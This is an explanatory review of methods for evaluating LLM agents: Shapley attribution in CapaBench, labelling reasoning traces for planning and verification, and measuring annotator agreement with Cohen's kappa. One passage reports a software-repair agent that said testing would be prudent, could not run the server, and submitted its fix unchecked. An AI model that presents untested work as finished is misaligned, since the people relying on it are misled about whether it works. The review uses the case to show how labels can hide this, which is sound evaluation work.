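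A model that already succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points from any aid. To compare models of different sizes fairly, Rakhsha and colleagues therefore gave larger models longer tasks, so that every model succeeded about 30% of the time in ListWorld and TreeWorld and 75% in GridWorld.

No single ability was the bottleneck. Replacing the history helped Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. The larger models tended to gain more from being told the current situation, which was the most useful aid in TreeWorld but did little in GridWorld. Gemma 3 models gained very little from planning in ListWorld, although the paper's abstract singles it out as consistently helpful.

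These experiments don't isolate planning completely, because the agent still has to understand and follow the hint. An agent that carried out every planning hint correctly would always succeed, so any remaining failures must come from errors in carrying out the hints. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding an oracle for instruction following.

They also measured *step accuracy*, the share of actions that were optimal, and found that it could exceed 60% while the success rate was close to zero. In ListWorld, one wrong deletion makes success impossible. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being right, an agent completes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time, compared with 82% if the chance is 99%. A small improvement in one ability can therefore have a large effect on success or almost none, depending on how reliable the rest of the agent is.

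### Shapley values in CapaBench

In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) swapped parts of the agent instead of giving it hints. In their benchmark, CapaBench, the agent has four modules, which handle planning, reasoning, action and reflection. A weak model, Llama 3 8B, runs all four by default. They replace it with the model under test in every possible combination of modules and measure the success rate of each of the 16 resulting agents.

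In algebra, the default agent solved 21.6% of the problems. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the planning module alone lowered this to 18.4%, although the paper calls the change an improvement. Using Claude for both planning and action raised the score to 63.2%, and using it for reasoning too raised it to 78.0%. Upgrading planning alone may not have helped because a good plan is of little use to a model too weak to carry it out. Testing one module at a time would have missed most of the gain.

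The *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, deals with this by averaging a module's contribution over every order in which the evaluators could swap the modules in. For module *i* it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of modules, *S* is a set of modules that the test model already runs, and *v* is the success rate. The sum covers every *S* that doesn't include *i*. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the modules in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

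Two modules can be swapped in only two orders. Take the algebra figures for planning and action, and suppose that Claude in the action module alone would score 55%:

| Order | Planning adds | Action adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning first | 18.4 − 21.6 = −3.2 | 63.2 − 18.4 = 44.8 |
| Action first | 63.2 − 55.0 = 8.2 | 55.0 − 21.6 = 33.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 39.1 |

The values always add up to the total gain. Here, the two values add up to 41.6 points, the gain from 21.6% to 63.2%. For Claude on operating-system tasks, the values were 7.8 for planning, 45.8 for reasoning, 7.1 for action and −0.8 for reflection, which add up to the gain of 59.8 points apart from rounding.

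Because the formula guarantees that sum, it is no evidence that the modules work independently. A better test is to build an agent from several models' modules and see whether their values predict its score. Yang and colleagues built such agents, choosing the modules by Shapley value. Assuming that each module came from the model with the highest value for it, these are the success rates in per cent:

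| Task | Predicted by adding the values | Measured | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 62.6 | 43.3 | 37.5 |
| Ticket ordering | 95.8 | 67.2 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics | 96.1 | 83.8 | 86.6 |
| Theorem proving | 86.6 | 86.8 | 85.3 |

Adding the modules' Shapley values gives a good estimate of the combined agent's score in theorem proving, where the action module accounts for most of the gain, but overestimates the score by 12 to 29 points in the other three tasks. In mathematics, the combined agent did worse than Qwen2.5-32B running all four modules. Shapley values are a reasonable guide to which module deserves attention, but they don't reliably predict how a new combination will score.

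The values also depend on the default model. When Yang and colleagues replaced Llama with GPT-3.5 as the default in a robot task, 92% of pairs of tested models kept the same order for reasoning, but only 58% did for reflection, close to the roughly 50% expected from random reordering.

### Whether the components add up

Played rate and quality are also hard to separate, because the clemscore multiplies them. Huq and Madhyastha's training raised the clemscore by 45.2 points. If the played rate had risen first, it would have added 22.8 points and quality 22.4. If quality had risen first, it would have added only 7.7 points and the played rate 37.5. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 30.2 for the played rate and 15.0 for quality. All three divisions are arithmetically correct, so a claim about how many points rule-following contributed means little unless it specifies the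 method. Reporting both components before and after training avoids the problem.

A deeper objection is that one weakness can lower both the rule-following score and the skill score. An agent that loses track of a chessboard will make illegal moves as well as bad legal ones. In one of Li's Wordle transcripts, the model correctly worked out the positions of two letters and then guessed "ringer", which has six letters instead of five. The program aborted the episode because the guess broke a rule, though the model's mistake was failing to find a word that met all the requirements. In Taboo, avoiding the forbidden words is both a rule and the main difficulty of the game. Chalamalasetti and colleagues suggest this may be why GPT-4 failed to complete some Taboo episodes.

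There is also evidence that the components can change separately. Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the played rate in Taboo rose from 29% to 69%, while quality stayed about the same (76 and 72). Chalamalasetti and colleagues attribute this to training that made the newer model better at following instructions without changing what it knew about words. The played rate therefore measures rule-following best in games whose rules concern the form of the answer. Where following the rules takes skill, as in Taboo, a low played rate may mean the agent understood the rules but wasn't good enough to keep to them.

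## Sorting reasoning traces into patterns such as planning and verification

An agent that follows the rules but still loses may have had no plan, or it may have planned well and missed an error. Evaluators examine the agent's reasoning trace to find out which. Traces can be thousands of words long, so evaluators usually have another LLM, the *annotator model*, attach a *pattern label* such as "planning" or "verification" to each piece of text. They then count the labels.

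The procedure has five steps: choosing the categories, cutting the trace into units, prompting the annotator model, constraining its output, and aggregating the labels. A different choice at any step can change the result even if the agent's behavior is the same.

### Categories and units

Some evaluators borrow their categories from research on human thinking. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) adapts a 1985 framework for how people solve mathematics problems and labels each sentence of a trace as Read, Analyze, Explore, Plan, Implement, Verify, Monitor or Answer. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) uses a scale of thinking skills from education that ranks recalling a fact below applying it, and applying it below evaluating a result.

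Others derive the categories from the traces. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, read 48 traces from models that were writing or repairing code, and revised their list over four rounds until they needed no new categories. The final list had six: Sensemaking (restating or clarifying the task), Diagnosis and Localization (finding the cause of a failure), Strategy Formation, Verification, Revision and Repair, and Closure. *TRACES* (2026) used an LLM to read traces and suggest names for the kinds of step in them. The researchers then merged the suggestions by hand into 13 or 14 types. For example, "confirmation", "backward calculation" and "assumption checking" all became Verification.

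The list of categories limits what an evaluator can find. When Huang and colleagues' human annotators labelled another 104 traces, Diagnosis and Localization covered 46.1% of the segments in bug fixing and none in code generation, where there was no failure to diagnose. Verification covered 34.3% in code generation but only 4.8% in bug fixing. Huang and colleagues point out that the bug-fixing prompts often included a failing test. The models used it as evidence of where the fault lay, so the text about it counted as diagnosis, and the low verification figure doesn't mean the models were careless about bugs.

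The evaluator also has to decide how much text gets one label. Splitting traces by layout is easy to automate. For example, Huang and colleagues cut traces at blank lines, then cut any segment longer than about 220 tokens at words such as "Now", "Wait" and "Then". Segments follow the reasoning more closely when they are split by function, as in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*. Its prompt calls for a new segment whenever the model finishes one mental operation, so a segment may be several sentences or a single clause.

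The way a trace is split changes how many patterns are counted. If a paragraph checks three squares of a maze for obstacles, one per sentence, it counts as one verification when the trace is split by paragraph and three when it is split by sentence.

### Prompting the annotator and constraining its output

Many units fit the definitions of two categories, so prompts add rules for borderline cases. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a series of "not this if" clauses. Under these rules, checking a result that the model has already computed is verification, and changing course after a failed check is backtracking. Moving on to the next calculation is not backtracking, and repeating an earlier answer goes under "other".

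*Cognitive Profiling* ranks the labels instead. If an evaluation includes some calculation, the whole segment gets the higher label, Evaluate. This settles many cases quickly, but the calculation is not counted.

The annotator also needs to see enough of the trace to tell what each step does. According to the guidelines in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, a sentence may contain a keyword but serve a different purpose than the keyword suggests, depending on the text around it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, showed their annotator each step on its own. A step that reads "So the answer is 12" could then be a first result, a repetition or the end of a successful check.

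A program can catch some of the annotator's mistakes if the output format is constrained. If the sentences are numbered and the annotator must return each number with a short reason and a category, the program can detect skipped sentences and invented categories. If the annotator must copy the text word for word into segments, the program can check that the joined segments match the original trace. These checks can confirm that the annotator labelled the right text, but not that the labels are correct.

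### Labelling a six-sentence trace

Take the puzzle with six players again. The agent has asked about players 1, 2 and 3, and the reply was 0, which means that most of them are impostors. Before its second query, it writes this (invented) trace:

1. The reply was 0, so at least two of players 1, 2 and 3 are impostors.
2. There are at most four impostors in total, so at most two of players 4, 5 and 6 are impostors.
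3. Let me check whether player 4 is one of them.
4. If I ask about 1, 2 and 4 and the reply is 1, then player 4 is honest.
5. I should double-check that: at least one of players 1 and 2 is an impostor, so if player 4 were one too, the reply would be 0.
6. I'll ask about 1, 2 and 4.

The first two sentences are inferences, since in each the agent draws a conclusion from known facts. The third is planning, because the agent is deciding what to find out next. It contains the word "check", but it isn't verification because the agent has no result to check yet.

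Annotators will label sentence 4 as inference if they go by its form and as planning if they go by its purpose, which is to choose a query. In sentence 5, the agent announces a check and then carries it out through another inference, so the sentence could count as verification, inference, or a plan followed by an inference. In sentence 6, the agent is either planning or announcing an action it has already chosen.

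An annotator could therefore find either one plan or four in this trace. Sentences 3 to 6 could count as one plan because they all help choose a single query, or sentences 3, 4 and 6 and the opening words of sentence 5 could each count as a separate plan. Human annotators face the same difficulty. In an example from *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), one annotator labelled "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X" as reasoning and another labelled it as planning.

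### The four patterns in MTR-Bench

MTR-Bench has four categories, which Li and colleagues define as follows:

- **Associate:** the model refers back to the original problem.
- **Verify:** it reviews its reasoning and looks for errors.
- **Plan:** it works out a strategy for the coming turns.
- **Feedback:** it reasons from the monitor's earlier replies.

None of the four categories is for ordinary inference, so an inference counts only if it also fits one of them. Sentence 2 of the invented trace fits two categories because it recalls the limit of four impostors from the problem and depends on the monitor's reply.

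In the paper's pseudocode, the annotator model receives each turn's reasoning but not the problem or the monitor's replies, so it has to judge from the wording whether a fact came from the problem or from a reply. The pseudocode doesn't specify how the annotator splits the text or whether a sentence can count under two patterns.

The score for a pattern J is its average count per turn:

PA(J) = Σ r(J, c, i) / Σ T(c)

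Here r(J, c, i) is the number of times pattern J occurs in turn *i* of episode *c*, and T(c) is the number of turns in that episode. The first sum covers every turn of every episode, and the second covers every episode.

This formula pools the turns of all episodes, so long episodes count more than short ones. Dividing by turns also gives higher scores to models that do more of their thinking in each turn. A model that makes 12 plans in 4 turns scores 3, while one that makes 12 plans in 12 turns scores 1.

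Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to annotate the traces of three reasoning models. These are the counts per turn for Information Probing, the class of tasks that includes Find the Impostors. The percentages are each pattern's share of the model's labels.

| Model | Associate | Verify | Plan | Feedback | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 11.1 (40%) | 6.9 (25%) | 2.3 (8%) | 7.2 (26%) | 27.5 |
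| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6 (43%) | 6.6 (27%) | 2.2 (9%) | 5.2 (21%) | 24.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 7.6 (48%) | 2.7 (17%) | 2.7 (17%) | 3.0 (19%) | 16.0 |

The distilled model planned about as often as QwQ-32B (2.7 times per turn against 2.3), but planning made up 17% of its labels, against 8% for QwQ-32B. The share is higher mainly because the distilled model has far fewer labels of the other kinds. A reader who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that it planned much more often.

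The gap in verification is more convincing because QwQ-32B has 2.6 times as many Verify labels per turn and they make up a larger share of its total. The difference of 0.4 plans per turn is small compared with the range of defensible counts for the six-sentence trace. Using the same annotator for every model makes the comparison fairer, but the annotator may still respond to one model's writing style more than another's.

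Li and colleagues also report notably more planning in the games than in other tasks, and suggest that competition demands it. All three models did plan more in the games than in Information Probing, but R1 averaged fewer plans per turn in the games (3.1) than in State Operation (3.8), the class that includes the maze. Planning made up a larger share of R1's labels in the games (19% against 17%), so where R1 planned most depends on the measure.

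### How verbosity affects the numbers

A count per turn measures how often a pattern occurs. A share is the percentage of all labels that belong to one category, so when one share rises, the combined share of the others must fall. *Presence* is the percentage of turns in which a pattern occurs at least once.

Suppose model A writes one plan, two inferences and one check in every turn, and model B does the same but goes through the check six times.

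| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plans per turn | 1 | 1 |
| Checks per turn | 1 | 6 |
| Plans as a share of labels | 25% | 11% |
| Checks as a share of labels | 25% | 67% |
| Turns with a plan | 100% | 100% |
| Turns with a check | 100% | 100% |

If model B's six checks all repeat the same calculation, the fairest comparison is whether each model checks its work at all, because the repetition adds nothing, but the number of checks is a better measure if each one tests a different assumption. The share of planning is misleading in either case, because it falls by more than half even though both models plan equally often.

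Presence, however, stops distinguishing between models once their traces are long. If MTR-Bench's Verify labels fell at random across turns, QwQ-32B's average of 6.9 per turn would put at least one in 99.9% of its turns, and the distilled model's average of 2.7 would put at least one in 93%. Real labels probably cluster, and an average doesn't show how. A model that averages two plans per turn over ten turns might plan twice in each turn, or make all 20 plans in the first turn and never revise them.

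Another option is to report labels per 1,000 tokens. This corrects for length, but it also lowers the score of a model that explains each step more fully. Li and colleagues compare text length only for R1 and QwQ-32B. R1 used less text on 55% of the Information Probing problems, which fits its slightly lower counts. The distilled model may also write shorter traces, but that alone wouldn't explain its results, because its planning count should then have fallen along with the others.

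Evaluators can also weight each label by the length of the text it covers. Huang and colleagues describe a trace in which Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens before producing a 12-line function that finds the two closest numbers in a list. The model used 2,923 of those tokens (39%) to revise code and 211 (3%) to check the solution. Counting segments would give a long revision and a brief check the same weight if each formed one segment.

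To study the order of the steps, Huang and colleagues merged neighbouring segments with the same label, so that six checks in a row counted as one. In code generation, 46% of transitions from Strategy Formation went to Verification, and 60% of transitions from Verification went back to Strategy Formation. The models often moved back and forth between choosing an approach and testing it, which the overall shares of the two categories wouldn't show.

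### Act-ONOMY's taxonomy and quotations

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, present a much finer taxonomy called Act-ONOMY. It has ten actions, divided into 46 subactions and 120 leaf categories. The actions are grounding (exchanging information with users, tools or surroundings), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory.

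Gao and colleagues built their list of action categories mainly from research papers. An LLM extracted 780 sentences about agents' behaviour from 35 papers. The researchers reserved seven papers for testing and discarded eight as off-topic, leaving 565 sentences from 20 papers. They took the first version of the list from an existing theory of how language agents work. For each sentence, the LLM then suggested a category from the list or proposed a new one, and a co-author accepted, renamed, replaced or discarded the suggestion. The list grew from six categories to 13 before the team merged overlapping ones and settled on ten. The seven reserved papers produced no new categories.

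The finest level has less support: the final version cites 158 descriptions for its 120 leaf categories, an average of about 1.3 each. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that papers may describe what an agent was designed to do and leave out behaviors that appear only in its traces.

To apply the taxonomy, they use an LLM in a six-step pipeline:

1. Divide the trajectory into turns, each with an observation, a thought and an action.
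2. Find the passages in the thoughts and actions that indicate a behaviour.
3. Give each passage an action, a subaction and a leaf category, or propose a new subaction or leaf if none fits.
4. Look up ambiguous passages in a library of similar cases that people have already decided.
5. Calculate statistics, divide the episode into phases and summarise each phase.
6. Present the results as a profile in which every label appears with the words it is based on.

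The quotations let a reader check a label without searching the whole trace. In one episode, a software-repair agent wrote that "it would be prudent to test that the changes have the desired effect", then noted that it couldn't run the server it needed and submitted its work anyway. The pipeline labeled the quoted passage as evaluating, with the leaf category "Plan verification step". A reader who only counted evaluating labels would think the agent had checked its work, but the quotation and the leaf category show that it had only intended to.

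Act-ONOMY defines planning as deciding what to do next, reasoning as producing new content from information the agent already has, and evaluating as judging quality or correctness. Under these definitions, a plan to run a test could count as planning or evaluating. Another scheme might classify it differently, so "planning" may cover different sentences in two evaluations that both report it.

Evaluators also cannot compare raw label counts between schemes. In two episodes that Gao and colleagues analyse closely, the pipeline assigned 3.3 labels per turn, compared with 27.5 for QwQ-32B in MTR-Bench. The agents, the tasks and the rules for assigning labels all differed.

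Gao and colleagues compare agents by the share of labels in each category. SWE-agent and HyperAgent both repair software, but across 100 episodes each, executing made up 29.5% of SWE-agent's labels and 17.3% of HyperAgent's, while reasoning made up 15.7% and 24.0%. The pipeline labels actions as well as thoughts, so an agent that writes little before it acts will have a high share of executing, even though its model may have reasoned at length without showing it. The shares also reflect an agent's prompt and tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that the agents' workflows and the sampled tasks may explain some of the difference between SWE-agent and HyperAgent, and that a mathematics agent's high share of evaluating, 13.6%, may reflect instructions to verify its answers.

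### ReasoningFlow's graph of steps and links

ReasoningFlow turns a trace into a graph, in which each step is a *node* and labelled links run from earlier nodes to later ones. Unlike a list of labels, the graph shows which step a check applies to. Lee and colleagues usually treat a sentence as one node but split it if its clauses have different functions. For example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes an inference and a plan.

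Each node has one of eight labels. Reasoning nodes contain new inferences, Planning nodes introduce what comes next, and Reflection nodes contain opinions about earlier steps. The other five labels are Fact, Restatement, Assumption, Example and Conclusion. Text the model receives, such as the problem or a tool's reply, forms separate Context nodes.

There are 14 kinds of link. An "infer" link leads from a premise to its result, and an "execute" link leads from a plan to the step that carries it out. An "attack" link leads from a node to a later one that contradicts or corrects it, and a "support" link leads to a later node that reaches the same claim independently.

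In this scheme, verification is a "verify" link from the step in doubt to the Planning node that begins the check, not a node label. Sentence 5 of the invented trace would become two nodes, the plan "I should double-check that" and the inference that follows. A "verify" link would lead from sentence 4 to the plan, and an "execute" link from the plan to the inference. An evaluator who counted only node labels would find a plan and an inference but no verification.

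The links can distinguish checks that correct something from checks that only repeat an answer, and they show when a check happens. In traces from reasoning models, Lee and colleagues found an average of 19.1 checks on intermediate steps and 6.1 on a complete answer, which a single count of verification would combine.

An LLM builds the graph by cutting the trace into nodes, labeling them, and finally finding the links that lead into each node. The last stage takes one request per node. QwQ-32B's traces averaged 455.6 nodes on a set of competition mathematics problems, so linking a typical trace took hundreds of requests. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and note that many uses need only the node labels.

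Calculating the share of each node–link–node combination, such as Reasoning–verify–Planning, lets evaluators compare models whose traces differ in length. These profiles differed mainly by subject (mathematics, science or argument) and less by model, so an evaluator comparing two agents' patterns should use the same tasks for both. The traces came from single questions. In an interactive episode, the environment's replies would appear as Context nodes throughout the graph.

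### Keywords, annotator models and unsupervised discovery

Searching for keywords takes much less compute than asking an LLM, and it gives the same result every time. Zhang and colleagues list phrases such as "wait", "make sure" and "let me check" as signs of *reflection* (a model checking its earlier steps), and "alternatively" and "another approach" as signs of backtracking. In the invented trace, a search for these phrases would flag sentence 3, which says "Let me check" but is a plan. It would miss sentence 5, which is a real check, because "double-check" isn't on the list.

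Zhang and colleagues compared the keyword method with three annotator models on their own traces, and every pair of methods gave the same label to more than 85% of the steps. This agreement is hard to interpret because the comparison included an "others" category for everything except reflection and backtracking. If 85% of the steps belonged there, a program that always answered "others" would reach the same agreement without recognising any checks. Keywords also probably work best on models that habitually begin their checks with "Wait".

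An annotator model can recognise a check however the agent words it, provided that someone has defined the category. In their main method, Zhang and colleagues looked for patterns without defining them first. An LLM represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers called *activations*. They recorded the activations at the end of each reasoning step as a small model (1.5 billion parameters) solved 500 mathematics problems. They then used these lists, without pattern labels, to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that learns to rebuild each list by combining a few items from a fixed set of 2,048 components.

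The components come without names, so Zhang and colleagues interpreted them by having GPT-5 label the steps as reflection, backtracking or other, and looking at which components were most active in each group. They found the components without supervision, but interpreting them still relied on an annotator model and on categories people had chosen.

Zhang and colleagues weakened or strengthened the reflection components while the model was writing, which changed how often it checked itself. On one set of competition problems, the number of reflection steps fell from 90.5 to 58.6 at the strongest suppression and rose to 166.9 at the strongest amplification. This shows that the components affect the behaviour, which labels alone couldn't show.

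The researchers also searched for components that made the model more certain of its next word, a trait that no short list of keywords would capture. Strengthening these components reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. This search also relied on a human category, because the researchers chose certainty as the target. It requires access to the model's activations, which companies generally don't provide for closed models, so evaluators of those models have to work from whatever reasoning text the company makes visible.

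## Checking an LLM's labels against human coders

Pattern counts are useful only if the annotator model labels text much as a careful person would. MTR-Bench reports no comparison of its annotator's labels with human labels in its main text or method appendices, so figures such as QwQ-32B's 6.9 checks per turn have an unknown error. Other researchers have compared their annotator models with people, and their results range from close agreement to no agreement.

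### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It is misleading when a label is rare. If two annotators each pick five of 100 steps at random and label them backtracking, they will agree on about 90 steps, because both leave most steps unlabelled.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator used the label as often as they actually did but assigned it at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

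In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for stable traits, such as a habit of stating plans, in agents built on 80 models. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to label 947,383 steps. A step is one model output with its reasoning, message and tool calls. GPT-OSS-120B copied up to three short quotes from each step and gave each quote one of the ten actions in Act-ONOMY, the taxonomy by Gao and colleagues. To check the labels, one person labelled 56 steps from eight trajectories, or about one step in 17,000.

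The person found planning in 11 of the 56 steps and the model found it in 22, with a kappa of 0.22. The paper doesn't give the full table, but only one set of whole numbers fits those three figures:

| | Model: planning | Model: no planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: planning** | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| **Person: no planning** | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| **Total** | 22 | 34 | 56 |

The two agreed on 37 of the 56 steps (7 + 30), so pₒ is 66.1%. By chance, both would have chosen planning in 7.7% of steps (11/56 × 22/56) and neither would have chosen it in 48.8% (45/56 × 34/56), so pₑ is 56.5%. Kappa is then (0.661 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) = 0.22.

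The model labeled most of the steps that the person labeled as planning, but two thirds of its planning labels were on steps where the person saw no planning. The sample is too small to measure agreement very precisely. If the two had agreed on one more planning step, with the same totals, kappa would have risen to 0.30.

### All the labels on the 56 steps

The same reconstruction works for the other actions. In this table, the "Both" and "Raw agreement" columns are reconstructed and the rest are published:

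| Action | Person | Model | Both | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executing | 41 | 34 | 28 | 66% | 0.25 |
| Grounding | 16 | 23 | 8 | 59% | 0.11 |
| Memory | 13 | 0 | 0 | 77% | 0.00 |
| Planning | 11 | 22 | 7 | 66% | 0.22 |
| Retrieval | 11 | 5 | 4 | 86% | 0.43 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 18 | 4 | 68% | 0.14 |
| Evaluating | 7 | 9 | 0 | 71% | −0.16 |
| Reflecting | 6 | 2 | 0 | 86% | −0.06 |
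| Deciding | 4 | 3 | 1 | 91% | 0.24 |

Neither annotator ever used the tenth action, learning.

Evaluating is the action closest to what other schemes call verification. The human coder found it in seven steps and the model in nine, with no steps in common. Raw agreement is still 71%, because neither found it in the other 40 steps. Raw agreement is also misleading for memory, where it is 77% even though the model never used the label.

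Zhao and colleagues also report a pooled kappa of 0.30, calculated over 560 yes-or-no decisions, one for each of ten actions at each of 56 steps. The reconstructed tables reproduce that figure and the published F1 score of 0.45, which measures how far the two sets of labels overlap. The reconstruction used neither figure, so the tables are probably right.

The pooled kappa is higher than most of the nine separate kappas, which average 0.13. Pooling assumes a single chance rate for all ten actions, so it raises measured agreement when both annotators use "executing" often and "learning" never. Of the 52 labels they shared, 28 were "executing", which takes little judgement to assign because annotators only have to notice that the agent ran a command.

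When an LLM's labels are compared with only one person's, a disagreement doesn't show which of them was wrong. Some disagreements may come from the person's mistakes, or from categories that readers would apply differently.

### Finding a passage and labelling it

Gao and colleagues got much better results with the same ten actions. An LLM and the main human coder each labelled 20 sentences that neither had used before, with a kappa of 0.74. But the sentences came from research papers about agents, and researchers tend to name an agent's action outright, as in a sentence about a planner that "formulates a comprehensive analysis workflow". An agent during a repair is more likely to write "Let me look at the config file first", which could be planning, retrieval or grounding.

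The kind of text can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues also compared human labels with those of three LLMs on 36 quotes, apparently from agents' trajectories, and kappa was between 0.66 and 0.79.

In both of those tests, the annotators were given a passage and only had to label it. In Zhao and colleagues' check, the person and the model each had to choose the passages first, and the person marked 131 while the model marked 140. If the person quotes a sentence about what to do next and the model quotes the sentence after it, they disagree about the step, even if each would have accepted the other's label. The limit of three quotes makes this more likely when a step is long. The annotator models also differed, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap between 0.74 and 0.30 comes from choosing passages. The 0.30 figure is more relevant for judging the trait study itself, because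 GPT-OSS-120B had to choose the passages in all 947,383 steps.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, also gave people passages that were already divided. GPT-5 had split solutions to mathematics and theorem problems into spans and labelled each with one of eight operations, such as recall, deduction or arithmetic. Three people labelled each of 84 spans, with up to 400 tokens of context. At least two of them agreed on 81 spans. GPT-5 matched the majority label on 64 of the 84 (76%), with a kappa of 0.715.

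That is good agreement, but it is weak evidence that the labels are reliable for the patterns that matter most in an interactive task. The eight operations did not include verification. The full scheme included "strategy validation" and "error detection", but these were too rare for the main analysis, and the human check did not cover them. Jeong and colleagues also kept only traces that led to correct answers, which probably contain fewer confused passages than an agent's failed episodes.

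The people who check the labels should also work independently of the LLM. For ReasoningFlow, the scheme that turns a trace into a graph, Lee and colleagues first had people annotate 31 traces from scratch, using a segmentation one author prepared. The annotators' agreement on step labels was 0.885 by Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Against these human annotations, the best LLMs had F1 scores of 0.865 for step labels and 0.646 for the links between steps.

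Lee and colleagues then checked 30 of the automatic annotations by editing the LLM's output. This gave F1 scores of 0.909 for labels and 0.869 for links. The traces were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but the rise in the link score from 0.646 to 0.869 is large. An editor who sees a plausible link is likely to leave it in, even if they wouldn't have drawn it themselves.

### Rare labels and unusual samples

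Raw agreement can make a useless label look sound, and few researchers remove such labels. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *BIASTRACE*, did. They studied how models reason about questions that invite social stereotypes, and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to label behaviours in the traces. Two people labelled 100 traces for comparison. These are the results for five of the eight labels:

| Behaviour | Raw agreement | Kappa |
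|---|---|---|
| Bringing in outside knowledge about a social group | 94% | 0.84 |
| Overthinking | 83% | 0.64 |
| Bringing in outside knowledge about the topic | 64% | 0.30 |
| Missing logic | 49% | 0.18 |
| Unresolved | 77% | 0.07 |

Ramineni and colleagues dropped the labels "missing logic" and "unresolved" because their kappas were below 0.3. "Unresolved" had higher raw agreement than a label they kept, the one for outside knowledge about the topic.

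Dropping weak labels keeps bad data out of the analysis but also limits the questions it can answer. Missing steps in an argument may well lead to biased answers, but the study couldn't test this because its judge couldn't detect the missing steps.

The paper reports using 21 traces to choose the judge and the prompt and 86 for the final test, which adds up to 107, not 100. The published kappas cover the whole labelled set, including the traces used to select the judge, so they may be slightly too high.

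Kappa also depends on how common the label is in the sample. Suppose an annotator model is right on 90% of the steps that have a label and 90% of the steps that don't. If half of the steps have the label, kappa is 0.80. If only 5% have it, kappa falls to 0.43, even though the model is just as accurate, because about two thirds of the labels it assigns are false alarms.

Researchers often choose their samples for human coding deliberately. Ramineni and colleagues gave 80% of the sampling weight to traces with wrong answers, although the Qwen3 models they sampled from were wrong less than 10% of the time. Jeong and colleagues took at most 12 spans per operation, although arithmetic was about 12 times as common as decomposition in the traces of one model. Such samples give human coders enough examples of each label, but kappa for the sample could be quite different from kappa for the full set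 of traces.

### Presence, counts and order

An annotator model may recognise a pattern but miscount how often it occurs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to count backtracking steps in the traces of 12 reasoning models. Two people also counted the steps in 60 traces from mathematics problems, science questions and law-school logic puzzles. Each person took 40, so 20 traces had two human counts.

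The model and the human coders agreed well on whether a trace contained any backtracking, with a kappa of 0.712. They agreed much less on the exact number of backtracking steps, where kappa was 0.234, and 0.145 for the logic puzzles. Roytburg and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model that suggests four approaches in a row, which might count as four backtracks, one lapse into uncertainty, or no backtracking at all.

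Kappa is a strict measure for exact counts because it treats seven against eight as a complete disagreement, the same as zero against eight. Roytburg and colleagues also averaged the two human counts wherever they had both, and an average such as 3.5 cannot equal the model's whole number.

They preferred Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two annotators put the traces in the same order. If a person counts 1, 2, 4 and 8 backtracks in four traces and the model counts 3, 5, 9 and 20, they disagree on every count, but their rank correlation is 1. The rank correlation between the model and the people was 0.717 overall. It was 0.91 between the two people on the 20 traces they both annotated.

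So a ranking of models by backtracking can be reasonable even if the underlying counts are unreliable. MTR-Bench's pattern scores are based on counts, which were the least reliable kind of figure here. This is another reason not to rely on small differences between its models.

### When people disagree with each other

A comparison with human labels is useful only if people can apply the categories consistently, and at first they often can't. When two of Act-ONOMY's creators independently labelled 15 sentences with a draft of the taxonomy, their kappa for the top-level actions was 0.53. They discussed the disagreements for about an hour and a half and wrote rules for the borderline cases, which led to the final version with ten actions. Kappa then rose to 0.87 on 20 new sentences.

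That result is convincing because the sentences were new. Ramineni and colleagues also refined their instructions after a pilot, in which kappa was 0.00 for one label and 0.25 for two others. After the refinement, kappa was 1.00 for six labels and 0.82 for overthinking, but they measured this on the same 12 traces they had just discussed. They describe agreement on the later 100 traces as strong but give no figure.

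Finer categories are harder to apply. When two people used Act-ONOMY to label 90 quotes from trajectories, their kappa was 0.81 for the ten actions, 0.44 for the 46 subactions and 0.27 for the 120 leaf categories. An LLM that has a kappa of 0.3 with a person on the leaf categories is doing about as well as a second person would, but this doesn't make its labels trustworthy, because nobody has yet shown what the right leaf labels are. An evaluator should probably report only the ten actions.

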